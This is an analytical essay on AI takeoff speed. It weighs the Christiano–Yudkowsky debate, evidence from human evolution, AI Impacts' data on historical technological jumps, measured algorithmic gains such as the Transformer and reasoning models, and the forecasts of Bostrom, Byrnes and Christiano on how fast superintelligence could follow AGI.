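Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, quotes this argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and finds it plausible but far from conclusive. He estimates a 50% chance that some simple change would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that AI developers will keep up with every simple and powerful improvement available to them.

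Ngo gives a 45% chance that the main reason no other animal developed a culture like ours is that natural selection wasn't directly favouring the necessary skills. Christiano's argument depends on this explanation. Language is no use to a speaker without a listener, and a listener may be lied to. But animals have evolved other kinds of cooperation despite such problems, often starting among relatives, so Ngo is not sure why culture should have been so much harder.

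Ngo gives 40% to the possibility that advanced culture is not very useful until an animal is already clever and sociable. The benefits could then appear quite suddenly. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly nine times out of ten. On average, the chain will break at the tenth learner. At 95% accuracy it will break at the twentieth, and at 99% at the hundredth. So steady improvement in copying leads to faster and faster improvement in how long knowledge survives. This would be true even if natural selection had favoured culture from the beginning, so it counts against Christiano's argument. Ngo gives the remaining 15% to the possibility that skills such as an infant's language learning are too complex to evolve until many other abilities are in place.

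Developers can miss simple ideas too. Many AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set out the limits of simple ones in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Ngo doubts that anyone who had seen only chimpanzees would have guessed how valuable cultural learning could be. Today's developers have the human example, but they still understand little about how their own systems work inside. They may also be unable to directly reward the general intelligence they want. If they train AI on tasks that are easy to score instead, general intelligence could arrive as a side effect, much as it did in evolution.

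A commenter on Ngo's essay *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* thought he was asking the wrong question. The commenter argued that what developers select for matters, not how well they select. Even if people were as blind as evolution, they could expect gradual progress as long as they kept judging AI systems by their usefulness.

I find support for this side in one of Ngo's own footnotes.

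An animal has to manage everything for itself, so one missing ability can make its other abilities useless. People can make up for the abilities an AI lacks, and customers were paying for language models well before the models could work alone for long.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* raises a different objection. Natural selection only takes small steps, so if small steps led to such a large change, there must be "cliffs" among the possible designs for minds, where a slight change makes a great difference. A deliberate search for greater ability is more likely to find one than a random search. A commenter replied that selection for general intelligence may have begun only recently and then made quick but smooth progress, which would not require a cliff.

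### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody had optimised apes or humans for usefulness, but he was more impressed by how widely human ability had spread. Our ancestors' brains evolved to chip stone axes and outwit other people, yet the same kind of brain can build a nuclear plant. Natural selection can add only so many genes in a few million years, so he concluded that some fairly small addition to a chimpanzee's mind must open up a huge range of subjects at once. He thought AI developers might come across something like it.

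He also rejected the assumption that a system with most of the technology will have much of the effect. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our "brain tech", but they have had far less than 10% of our impact on the world. Similarly, no cryptocurrency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions a year earlier.

Comparing humans with chimpanzees hides the intermediate stages, because the species in between are extinct. *Homo erectus* had a brain roughly two-thirds the size of ours, made hand axes and spread from Africa as far as Java. Like chimpanzees, it never reached the Moon, but it had a much greater effect on its surroundings than they did.

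Yudkowsky's main complaint was that Christiano was arguing from ignorance. Showing that AI development differs from evolution doesn't show that AI development will be smooth, and he thought Christiano was treating smoothness as the default without justifying it. He conceded that AI would very plausibly become general at an earlier and weaker stage than our ancestors did. But such an AI might already be far better than any early human at arithmetic or programming, and its developers could quickly give it a hundred times more compute, an increase no ape could make to its own brain.

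Christiano replied that large jumps usually happen where few people have been trying. He thought AlphaGo improved so sharply on earlier Go programs because a large laboratory had taken over a problem that individual programmers used to work on. He expected AGI to come from an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars and made the easy improvements. He also pressed Yudkowsky for predictions. For coding assistants such as OpenAI's Codex, then new, Christiano expected a series of gradually better products, with income that might start below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap in two.

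Coding assistants have since improved through many versions, much as Christiano expected, although their revenue grew far faster than he suggested. This is modest evidence for his view, since his prediction could more easily have been proved wrong than Yudkowsky's, but it isn't strong evidence against Yudkowsky, whose most confident claims are about what happens after AI crosses the threshold.

### Whether culture did most of the work

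The gap between humans and chimpanzees may have less to do with individual brains than this debate assumes. Stout and Hecht (2017) use the term "individual cognition" for theories that humans have more complex cultures mainly because individuals evolved to be more intelligent. In his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues instead that humans succeed because they are very good at learning from one another, so each generation can build on what earlier ones worked out.

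*Limits to Learning* applies Henrich's ideas to AI. It gives the example of European explorers who starved in the Arctic because they didn't know how to build snow houses, hunt local animals and make warm clothes as the Inuit did. The Romans had brains like ours, but in centuries of using their clumsy numerals, none of them came up with the system we use now, which reached Europe through Arabic mathematics. The essay concludes that individual chimpanzees and humans differ little or not at all in intelligence.

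Chimpanzees don't become scientists, or even fluent speakers, when people raise them. In the 1970s, researchers at Columbia University taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim, who learned about 125 signs but rarely combined them into anything like a sentence. Chimpanzees do have traditions. A primatologist writing in Inference describes how each community has its own tools and habits. The chimpanzees of Bossou, in Guinea, eat termites as they come out of the mound, but observers have not seen them use tools to reach the termites inside, as chimpanzees elsewhere do. However, chimpanzee traditions don't seem to build on each other as ours do.

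The timing supports Henrich. Our species is around 300,000 years old, but farming is only about 12,000. Humans 50,000 years ago had fire, good stone tools and probably language, but little sign of modern technology. Most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees opened later, without any comparable change in the brain. This also makes the idea of a chain reaction more precise. If a group loses knowledge faster than it adds it, its culture will stay small. A slight improvement in memory, copying or the size of the group could let it add knowledge faster than it loses it, and after that knowledge can keep growing for thousands of years.

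In 2013, Yudkowsky considered the possibility that people gained most of their advantage when they became able to accumulate knowledge, a one-time gain that a still more intelligent mind couldn't get again. He replied that we might be only 1% of the way over the threshold. People can't copy a skill directly from one brain to another, or make a thousand copies of Einstein who share their thoughts, but AIs might be able to do both. He was also very sceptical that all the big thresholds are behind us, given how young our species is.

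### Testing toddlers against apes

Esther Herrmann and her colleagues published the best-known experiment on this question in *Science* in 2007. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* gives the chimpanzees' average age as ten. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or picking the larger of two amounts. Others were social, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze.

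On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans got 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right, while both kinds of ape got about a third right. If humans had simply evolved more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead on the physical tasks too. Herrmann's team concluded that humans have special social skills that develop early and let them absorb their culture.

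The primatologists Frans de Waal, Christophe Boesch and others objected that the conditions weren't equal. Humans tested both groups, so only the children were dealing with their own species, and the children also had a parent with them. The children's age is another problem, because at two and a half they had most of their development ahead of them. A tie at that age can't show how much of an adult's ability to reason about the physical world comes from a better brain and how much from upbringing and school.

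Results from monkeys and birds raise further doubts about the tasks. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons got results largely comparable to those of apes, even though a macaque has about 6.4 billion neurons, less than a quarter as many as a chimpanzee. Ravens also performed much like great apes. The physical tasks may be too easy or too crude to detect differences in general intelligence, in which case the tie between toddlers and chimpanzees on them means little.

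The contrast between individual and cultural intelligence may be too sharp. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared two species of orangutan living under similar conditions in zoos. Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Borneans. This fits the idea that selection for learning from others also makes animals better at learning by themselves. Something similar could have happened to our ancestors, with culture favouring better brains and better brains improving the culture.

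### AI starts with human culture

A chimpanzee born with a talent for reading would not have benefited from it, because there was nothing to read. Developers of language models could benefit from every small improvement in a model's ability to learn from text, because a huge amount of text was available from the start. Our ancestors went from having very little shared knowledge to having a great deal, and an AI trained on the internet can't repeat that step. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that language and science may not be thresholds for AI. So to the extent that culture explains the human case, that case is weak evidence that language models will make sudden gains.

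*Limits to Learning* goes further and argues that a lack of data will hold back any AI, however intelligent. AlphaGo Zero, the forerunner of AlphaZero, overtook human players within days because self-play gave it unlimited data. Real-world data is much more limited because finding out what works usually takes experiments, many of which fail. This is a good reason to expect delays in biology or engineering, but it is less convincing for mathematics and programming, where software can check many attempts quickly.

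For the kind of AI that Byrnes expects, human culture could make a jump larger. Early humans may have had brains as good as ours, but they needed thousands of generations to build up the knowledge that makes such brains so powerful. A new AI that could learn as well as a person could get that knowledge from existing books and papers, and go from knowing nothing to knowing most of science as fast as it could read.

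AI may also still have a cultural threshold to cross. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new long-term memories, so a model like this loses much of what it works out in one job before it starts the next. If developers solve this, one copy could pass its discoveries to every other copy without the mistakes that arise when people teach each other. AI would then have a much better way to accumulate knowledge than we do. But Christiano's argument applies here too. An AI with a slightly better memory is a slightly better product, so companies have good reason to develop this ability in stages and sell each one.

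## How often a single discovery has caused a jump

The step from ape to human happened only once, and people still disagree about how sudden it was. The history of technology offers many more cases. If inventions often push progress decades ahead of its earlier course, we shouldn't be surprised if AGI does the same, but if they hardly ever do, anyone who expects it of AGI needs to explain why AGI is different.

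In 2018, AI Impacts called sudden jumps in progress very rare. It had then confirmed only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress. It kept looking, and its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 63 events that each put some measure of progress at least ten years ahead of its trend.

### How AI Impacts measures a jump

The team gathered about ninety suggestions of inventions and trends that might have involved a jump, partly by offering a reward. It then looked for historical data on things people would naturally want to improve, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day. As before, the team measured each jump in years of progress at the old rate. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the team also subtracted the years that had passed since the previous advance.

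Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new machine takes it to 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. Subtracting the elapsed time means that catching up with the old trend doesn't count as a jump. If nothing improves for a century and then one machine delivers exactly a century's worth of progress, the jump is zero.

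AI Impacts calls a jump large if it equals at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. It calls a jump robust if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new advance fell well outside any plausible continuation of it. Many of the trends consist of a few scattered records, and almost any new record looks surprising compared with a line drawn through them.

### What the search found

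*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends. Of these, 20 had at least one jump of ten or more years' worth of progress, and 12 (32%) had at least one that was both large and robust. Grace writes that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". Large robust jumps accounted for 14% of all progress in an average trend, but the chance of one in any given year was about 0.1%.

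Ten events produced all the large robust jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop flight across it, the Paris Gun (a German cannon of the First World War), the George Washington Bridge in New York, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile, and a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures.

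Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic case. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equaled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. A straight line through the same rounded figures would make it about three million years. Grace lists several possible explanations. Physicists had only recently discovered nuclear fission, which releases a different kind of energy from any earlier explosive. By the time anyone understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth building on a huge scale, and the United States spent the equivalent of $23 billion on it. A chain reaction also needs a minimum amount of material to work.

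However, the first nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to blow things up, although the evidence on this is weak. AI Impacts has a theory about why value for money might improve more smoothly than technical performance. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets reached 500 metres per second, manufacturers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullets would suddenly get much faster, but buyers would also pay much more for the guns, so they would get little more for their money.

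Several of the ten events involved no new principle. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a giant ship would be a good idea. Its holds were never full, and it lost money for years. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, but with a small payload and poor accuracy. Such a gun may have been possible long before anyone wanted one.

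The first non-stop Atlantic flight, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. For the speed at which a military payload could cross the ocean, this jump equalled 351 years of progress at the previous rate. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but this didn't affect the Atlantic record until a plane had the range to cross, and then 16 years of improvement counted all at once. Anyone following the speed and range of aeroplanes could have predicted the jump. Grace makes a similar point about the intercontinental missile. It coasts for most of its flight, so it has to travel at thousands of knots to cross the ocean at all, and the first one to do so was bound to break the record by a wide margin.

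An AI that lacks one essential ability could be like an aeroplane that lacks the range for its route. Its other abilities might improve for years with little effect on the number of jobs it can do alone. If developers then added the missing ability, those improvements would all become useful and the number of jobs automated would jump, but people who had tested the abilities separately would have had plenty of warning.

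Grace's figures also give some support to Christiano's claim that progress is smoother in whatever people are trying hardest to improve. She separated features of products, such as the size of a ship, from other measures, such as the total number of books printed. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 measures averaged 0.7. A feature often isn't the main thing customers pay for, so a single enthusiast can push it far beyond what anyone else has bothered to try.

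### How likely a jump is for a typical technology

The figure of 32% is probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that might contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* uses 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. It classifies 19 as having had a jump, 13 as possibly having had one and 18 as probably not. Twelve of the 50, or 24%, seemed to have had a big jump. If a third of those would pass AI Impacts' test for large and robust jumps, the rate is 4 in 50, or 8%. The classifications are the author's quick judgements, based mostly on Wikipedia articles.

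Someone from the AI Impacts project replied that the answer depends on how broadly "technology" is defined. Broad fields such as robotics and AI contain many narrower technologies, so they have many chances to produce a jump somewhere. But most of those jumps wouldn't matter much. A sudden improvement in diagnosing cancer would be less worrying than one in predicting geopolitics. The original author guessed that AI had about a 30% chance of a large robust jump at some point and, if it was going to have one, about a 2% chance each year, but admitted to having no principled method for these estimates.

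AI Impacts examined only two trends in AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that being four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning, was only a few years ahead of the previous trend in labelling images, and that trend was itself only two years long. (AI Impacts had also heard that AlphaZero was a jump in playing several games with one system, but had not investigated.)

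Ten years is a long time in AI, though. A system ten years ahead of the trend when ChatGPT came out in 2022 would have been ahead of anything available now. A three-year jump would not count in AI Impacts' totals, but it could leave governments and rival companies badly unprepared. The historical base rate is good evidence against jumps of many decades, but much weaker evidence against smaller jumps that would still matter.

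### Whether AGI could "start high"

The method needs at least two earlier figures to establish a trend, so it can't score the first example of something completely new. Any rise from zero would count as infinitely many years of progress. The first Xootr scooter, for example, raised the number of Xootr scooters from zero to one. AI Impacts sets such cases aside because they happen with every new product and are usually uninteresting.

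But AGI would be the first of its kind, so leaving out first appearances might exclude the cases that resemble it. AI Impacts discusses this objection under the name "starting high". The first aeroplane was already 40 feet wide, and no flying machines the size of an atom or an albatross came before it. The width of an aeroplane has little effect on society, but the first AGI might start high on something that has a large effect, such as the number of scientific discoveries a machine can make alone.

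AI Impacts replies that anything important usually belongs to some broader measure with a history. Machines that made discoveries alone would add to the total number of discoveries, which people have been increasing for centuries. If AGI suddenly transformed the economy, it would also suddenly increase the profit people could make from a given amount of money. So if the first appearance of something matters, it should also show up as a jump in an existing trend, and AI Impacts has already counted those jumps. This defends the counting method well, but it can't rule out that AGI will cause one of these rare jumps.

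Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, writes that the first version of a new technology is almost always terrible. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed within weeks, and a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The first transatlantic flight ended in a crash landing in Ireland. The first equipment for purifying penicillin didn't produce enough to save the first patient, and the first laser was too dim to photograph for publication. Korzekwa drew these examples from technologies that people had suggested as possible jumps and did not check the pattern systematically.

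The explanation is that it's easier to make something work at all if you don't also have to make it practical. Building a crude version also teaches inventors a lot about how to build a better one. Korzekwa's main exception is the nuclear bomb, and readers of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* argued about why. One thought the physics was enough to explain it, since fission releases about a million times as much energy per unit of weight as chemical explosives do. Even the crude Hiroshima bomb was far more powerful than any conventional bomb. The reply was that lasers have at least as great a physical advantage over other light sources, yet the first one was not very useful. Laser researchers could start with a bad one because trying again cost little. The Hiroshima bomb contained about a billion dollars' worth of enriched uranium, so its designers had a strong reason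 to make it useful at the first attempt.

In this respect, AI is more like the laser. The largest training runs are very expensive, but developers usually try out new methods on small models first, and they can sell systems that do only part of what they want. So the first AGI will probably have crude predecessors, though it might not take long to get from them to something powerful. By Korzekwa's figures, the intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, and about every six months for more than 15 years after the invention of the laser. The energy that conventional explosives released per unit of weight rose by 20% in the century before 1945. By 1960, some nuclear devices released a thousand times as much energy per unit of weight as the first one.

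The same commenter who stressed the physics of the bomb also complained that people can always find some measure on which progress looks smooth. If a machine improved itself from child-like ability to superintelligence in a day, somebody could later draw a graph showing that each version was only slightly better than the last. This is a fair objection to anyone who picks the measure after the event, but less of a problem for AI Impacts, which chose measures that seemed likely to contain jumps. It is still a good reason to use trends that people were already watching.

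### The Transformer

Language models offer a more direct test, because researchers can still train the old designs and compare them with new ones. Before the Transformer, many of the best language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM processes text one piece at a time and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer can directly access any earlier part of the text.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated which discoveries made language models more efficient to train. They measured efficiency improvements by the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. If an old method needs 10,000 operations and a new one gets the same result with 1,000, the gain is tenfold. Ho and colleagues had earlier used data from hundreds of published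 models to estimate a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but had not established where it came from.

The first experiments were ablations, which replace one part of a system with an older or simpler version to see how much worse it gets. They used a very small Transformer, with 3.6 million adjustable weights, and measured how much more compute it needed after each replacement to predict text equally well. A newer way of encoding each word's position in the text reduced the compute needed 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function, the rule that sets how strongly each unit responds, reduced it 1.17-fold. The largest single gain, 1.87-fold, came from changing where the network rescales its internal signals.

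Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for the move from LSTMs to Transformers, gives a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain from all the changes combined was only 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might run worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, and so we would overestimate how much of the progress in cars came from engines. Even after they added estimates from other papers for the improvements they couldn't test, their total was less than 100-fold, far below 22,000.

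They then looked at whether the gains grow with compute. They trained Transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million weights, and LSTMs over a similar range, and recorded how the error fell as compute increased. Some error always remains, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and they estimated this at 1.9 on their scale. The rest fell as a power of compute:

error − 1.9 = A × C<sup>−α</sup>

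Here C is the training compute, A is a constant for each design, and the exponent α determines how quickly the error falls as compute grows. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. If a Transformer gets ten times as much compute, an LSTM needs 10<sup>0.093/0.067</sup>, or about 24, times as much to reduce its error by the same factor. So the Transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in its compute. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at one level of error and 29-fold at a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that it was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 models.

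By contrast, a Transformer without four of the improvements made since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern Transformer's, so those improvements helped by roughly the same factor at every size.

The other important change was in how developers divided their compute between making a model larger and training it on more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published rules under which a developer with ten times as much compute would make the model about 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each in this case. Their rules are called "Chinchilla" scaling, after the model they trained. The two sets of rules give similar results at the scale Kaplan's team tested, but following the older rules wastes more compute as models grow.

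Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to a typical compute budget for a notable model in 2023 and got a total gain of 3,360-fold. Gains multiply, so the natural way to share out the credit is to add their logarithms:

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 2.55 | 72% |
| Corrected scaling rules | 3.7-fold | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | about 2.6-fold | 0.41 | 12% |
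| Total | 3,360-fold | 3.53 | 100% |

The top two rows add up to 3.12, which is 88% of 3.53. The rest is the small improvements and "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. The figure for mixture of experts, a twofold gain, comes from other papers.

All this depends on a very long extrapolation. The experiments used around 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations, while the 2023 budget is 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>, at least a hundred thousand times more. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the small-scale results held fixed. The LSTMs may also have underperformed, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and hardly any time on scaling up LSTMs. The study tested no improvements in training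 data, which may matter more than its estimates reflect. The finding that two changes account for most of the gain held up across the variations tested, so it is more reliable than the total.

### Why the Transformer's effect was gradual

These results partly support people who expect a few discoveries to matter enormously. One change of design, the Transformer, was worth more than all the other improvements in the study put together, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may also depend on finding new designs. But the Transformer's advantage was not yet 352-fold when it appeared, because it grew with scale, from less than tenfold in the smallest experiments to about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 and hundreds-fold at the scale of 2023. Most of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may be due to steady growth in compute, which made an existing discovery more valuable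 every year.

The paper's measure of progress depends on the baseline. In a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, each with more compute than the last, efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year even if nobody discovers anything new. Relative to ordinary Transformers of the same size, these models are always about twice as efficient, so the measured rate of progress is zero.

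We can also express these gains in years, roughly as AI Impacts does. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a 77-fold saving is worth about three years of growth in compute, and a 352-fold saving about four. This comparison is rough because it leaves out all other progress, but even the most important discovery in modern language modelling falls well short of a ten-year jump.

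The Transformer's value arrived gradually, but partly because people found it when budgets were small. If someone made a similar discovery today, developers would already have the hardware to use it at an enormous scale, and much of its value could arrive within a single training run. Investment in language models helps pay for that hardware, so it would make a jump from a different method larger.

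A discovery of this kind would also be easy to overlook. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose advantage grows with compute may look modest on small models, and that some methods might even do worse than existing ones until somebody scales them up. A small team could find such a method and drop it without recognizing its value. This weakens the argument that crude versions will give everyone plenty of warning.

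### Reasoning models

The Transformer study stops in 2023, before the next change that many people regard as a breakthrough. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first of its "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines whether progress sped up afterwards. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, looked at four measures:

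- its own Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests;
- the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, meaning the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time;
- an index of results on mathematics tests;
- an index of results on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, including a straight line, a smoothly accelerating curve, and separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models. It fitted each curve to the earlier results and checked how well the curve predicted the later ones, mainly over the following six months, so that no curve could score well just by matching the data used to fit it.

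On three of the four measures, the pair of lines fit best. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by a trend two to three times steeper than before. But some of the smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch can't rule out that progress was speeding up all along. On WeirdML, a single straight line fit best. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools on that test, which is not what developers have been training them for. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change.

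The jump itself was small, equal to about nine months of earlier progress. In an update with data up to September 2026, Epoch AI puts the trend for reasoning models at 137.3 points on its index on the day o1-preview came out. The trend for other models was then about 4.7 points lower, at 132.6, and rising by roughly 6 points a year. The size of the jump is uncertain because individual models often score a few points above or below their trend. GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model released less than six months later, scored slightly higher than o1-preview and o1-mini.

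The faster trend made much more difference. Reasoning models improved by about 14 points a year, and their trend had reached 162 by June 2026. The old trend would have reached about 144. Roughly a quarter of that 18-point lead came from the initial jump and the rest from the steeper slope. Grace noticed a similar pattern in her historical data. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. In superconductors, for example, the record temperature rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it.

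Reasoning models are a less clear case of a discovery. Epoch notes that within a few months, developers gave models more compute to use while answering, trained them more heavily with reinforcement learning and had them write out long chains of reasoning. None of these ideas was new. Researchers had been getting better answers by asking models to think step by step since at least 2022, and reinforcement learning is decades old. The advance was making them work well together at scale, and some of the improvement came from using more compute.

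In the discussion under *A prior for technological discontinuities*, one commenter argued that if a leap comes from spending more on a method with known returns, forecasters can see it coming by watching the spending. The commenter's example was a secret trillion-dollar AI project at a time when the largest projects cost about $100 million. Even such a project would have been slightly under four years ahead of the trend. Another commenter pointed out that sudden increases in spending caused several of the jumps on AI Impacts' own list, so such jumps shouldn't be treated as impossible.

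The three measures that showed the acceleration rely mostly on mathematics and programming. Software can check answers automatically in those fields, so developers can use reinforcement learning on a huge number of problems. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much where answers are harder to check.

Other companies soon caught up with OpenAI's advance. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, four months after o1-preview. R1 scored 139.7 on Epoch's index, higher than either of OpenAI's first two reasoning models.

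## How much work would remain after the discovery

A discovery can put AI well ahead of its old trend and still leave a lot of work to do. Other companies matched OpenAI's first reasoning models within months, but none had built AGI by then, let alone superintelligence. How long the remaining work takes depends on how hard the research is and how much effort goes into it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put these two quantities into an equation in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A reading guide to the book, *Superintelligence 6*, gives it as:

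rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people or machines put into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system more intelligent by a given amount. The equation is true by definition, and intelligence has no agreed unit, so it can't forecast anything on its own. But it shows that two very different situations can produce the same rise in intelligence.

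Suppose 60 points on some scale separate the first impressive AI of a new kind from superintelligence. If each point takes half a person-year of research, a team of 15 will gain 30 points a year and finish in two years, after 30 person-years of work. Now suppose each point takes 50,000 person-years. An effort equal to 1.5 million researchers, most of them AIs, will also finish in two years, but after 3 million person-years of work.

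A graph of ability over time looks the same whether the progress comes from a team of 15 or a much larger effort. But the small team could easily go unnoticed, while the larger effort would need an enormous number of chips and a great deal of money. Progress can even speed up while the research gets harder. If the work needed for each point of ability doubles every year but the effort triples, the rate of progress rises by 50% every year.

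Bostrom thought that AI might well be easy to improve once it reached human level. The last missing insight might come when everything else was already in place, an AI that could read as well as a person might quickly absorb the whole internet, and its owners could buy more hardware for it. The effort put into improving it would also rise, as success attracted investment and AI began to do the research itself. He concluded that the step from human level to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, though he didn't rule out decades.

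The guide does not find this argument persuasive. A commenter on it asked why an AI that could read at superhuman speed wouldn't have read most of the internet while it was still stupid. Similarly, if extra hardware is cheap and helpful, developers will probably have bought it already. Another commenter suggested that weaker AIs might not be able to read, but admitted that this would leave the sudden appearance of that ability unexplained. Evidence from language models has since supported the doubters on this point, because the models learned from much of the public internet long before they could reason as well as people.

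### Byrnes's forecast

Byrnes expects something like the team of 15. His estimate of 0 to 30 person-years covers only the work left after the new paradigm first does something impressive that language models can't, such as valuable intellectual work. *Foom & Doom 1* doesn't claim getting to that point will be easy. He guesses AGI is 5 to 25 years away, and he expects most of the work to come before anyone outside a small field is paying attention.

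He also expects the new paradigm to reach human level with a thousandth of the training compute that developers used for language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so a thousandth is about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup>. One gaming card might need many months or longer, so he thinks researchers would use something like ten H100s, data-centre chips that can each do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At full speed, ten would finish in about 23 days, close to his guess of a couple of weeks. Tens of thousands of groups worldwide could afford that.

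These figures rest on his opinions about which computations the brain performs, and he doesn't defend them in the essay. One commenter objected that the brain's real strength is moving signals between its parts, which graphics cards do badly, and that it would take 5,000 modern chips to match it. (The number came from OpenAI's o3 model, and the commenter hadn't checked it.)

Byrnes expects so little remaining work mainly because he thinks intelligence has a simple core. He also thinks that imitating human text made language models useful quickly but leaves them with a ceiling near existing human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to learn without that help, and for a long time it would be worse than a language model at anything people would pay for. Byrnes says that every obstacle to superintelligence he can imagine would also stop the system from becoming useful. Once it reached human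 level on its own, a little more research and longer training should take it further. He compares this to AlphaZero, which was hard to get to the level of a skilled player but then needed little extra work to become far better than any human.

He thinks developers would have plenty of ways to improve the system further. They could give it more of whatever corresponds to neurons, run it faster, make it more curious, or copy it and merge what the copies learned. He expects the whole stretch to take at most two years of calendar time. He doesn't rule out a single training run that starts below the level of "relevant to AGI" and ends at superintelligence. A developer with a big lead and good secrecy could choose to go slowly, but he expects that to add months rather than years.

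Byrnes's forecast is less bold than it sounds because he starts counting only once a new paradigm is impressive, which requires it to do things that language models can't. Language models have improved a great deal since he wrote in June 2025. The better they get, the more capable a new paradigm has to be at that starting point, and the less progress remains to be made afterward. His estimate could therefore turn out to be right partly because of the starting point he chose.

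The *AI 2027* scenario, with its millions of person-years of research, is more like the second case. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance is high but effort grows even faster. Byrnes's forecast does not depend on extra effort or on AI that improves itself. Governments could therefore slow the events of *AI 2027* by limiting large data centres, but those limits would hardly affect a small group with ten chips.

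### Christiano's forecast

Christiano expects the world to change a great deal before superintelligence arrives. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* quotes the principle behind this view, which is that it's usually easier to work out how to do a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. If many people are trying, and the worse version is almost as good, somebody will build it first. For the same reason, according to Astral Codex Ten, he expects AI that is mediocre at self-improvement to come before AI that is great at it, so AI research would speed up in stages.

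AI Impacts quotes a test he proposed for this forecast. He predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He also predicts that it will double over eight years before it first doubles within two. World output now grows about 2.8% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of 19% a year, which would be easy to notice.

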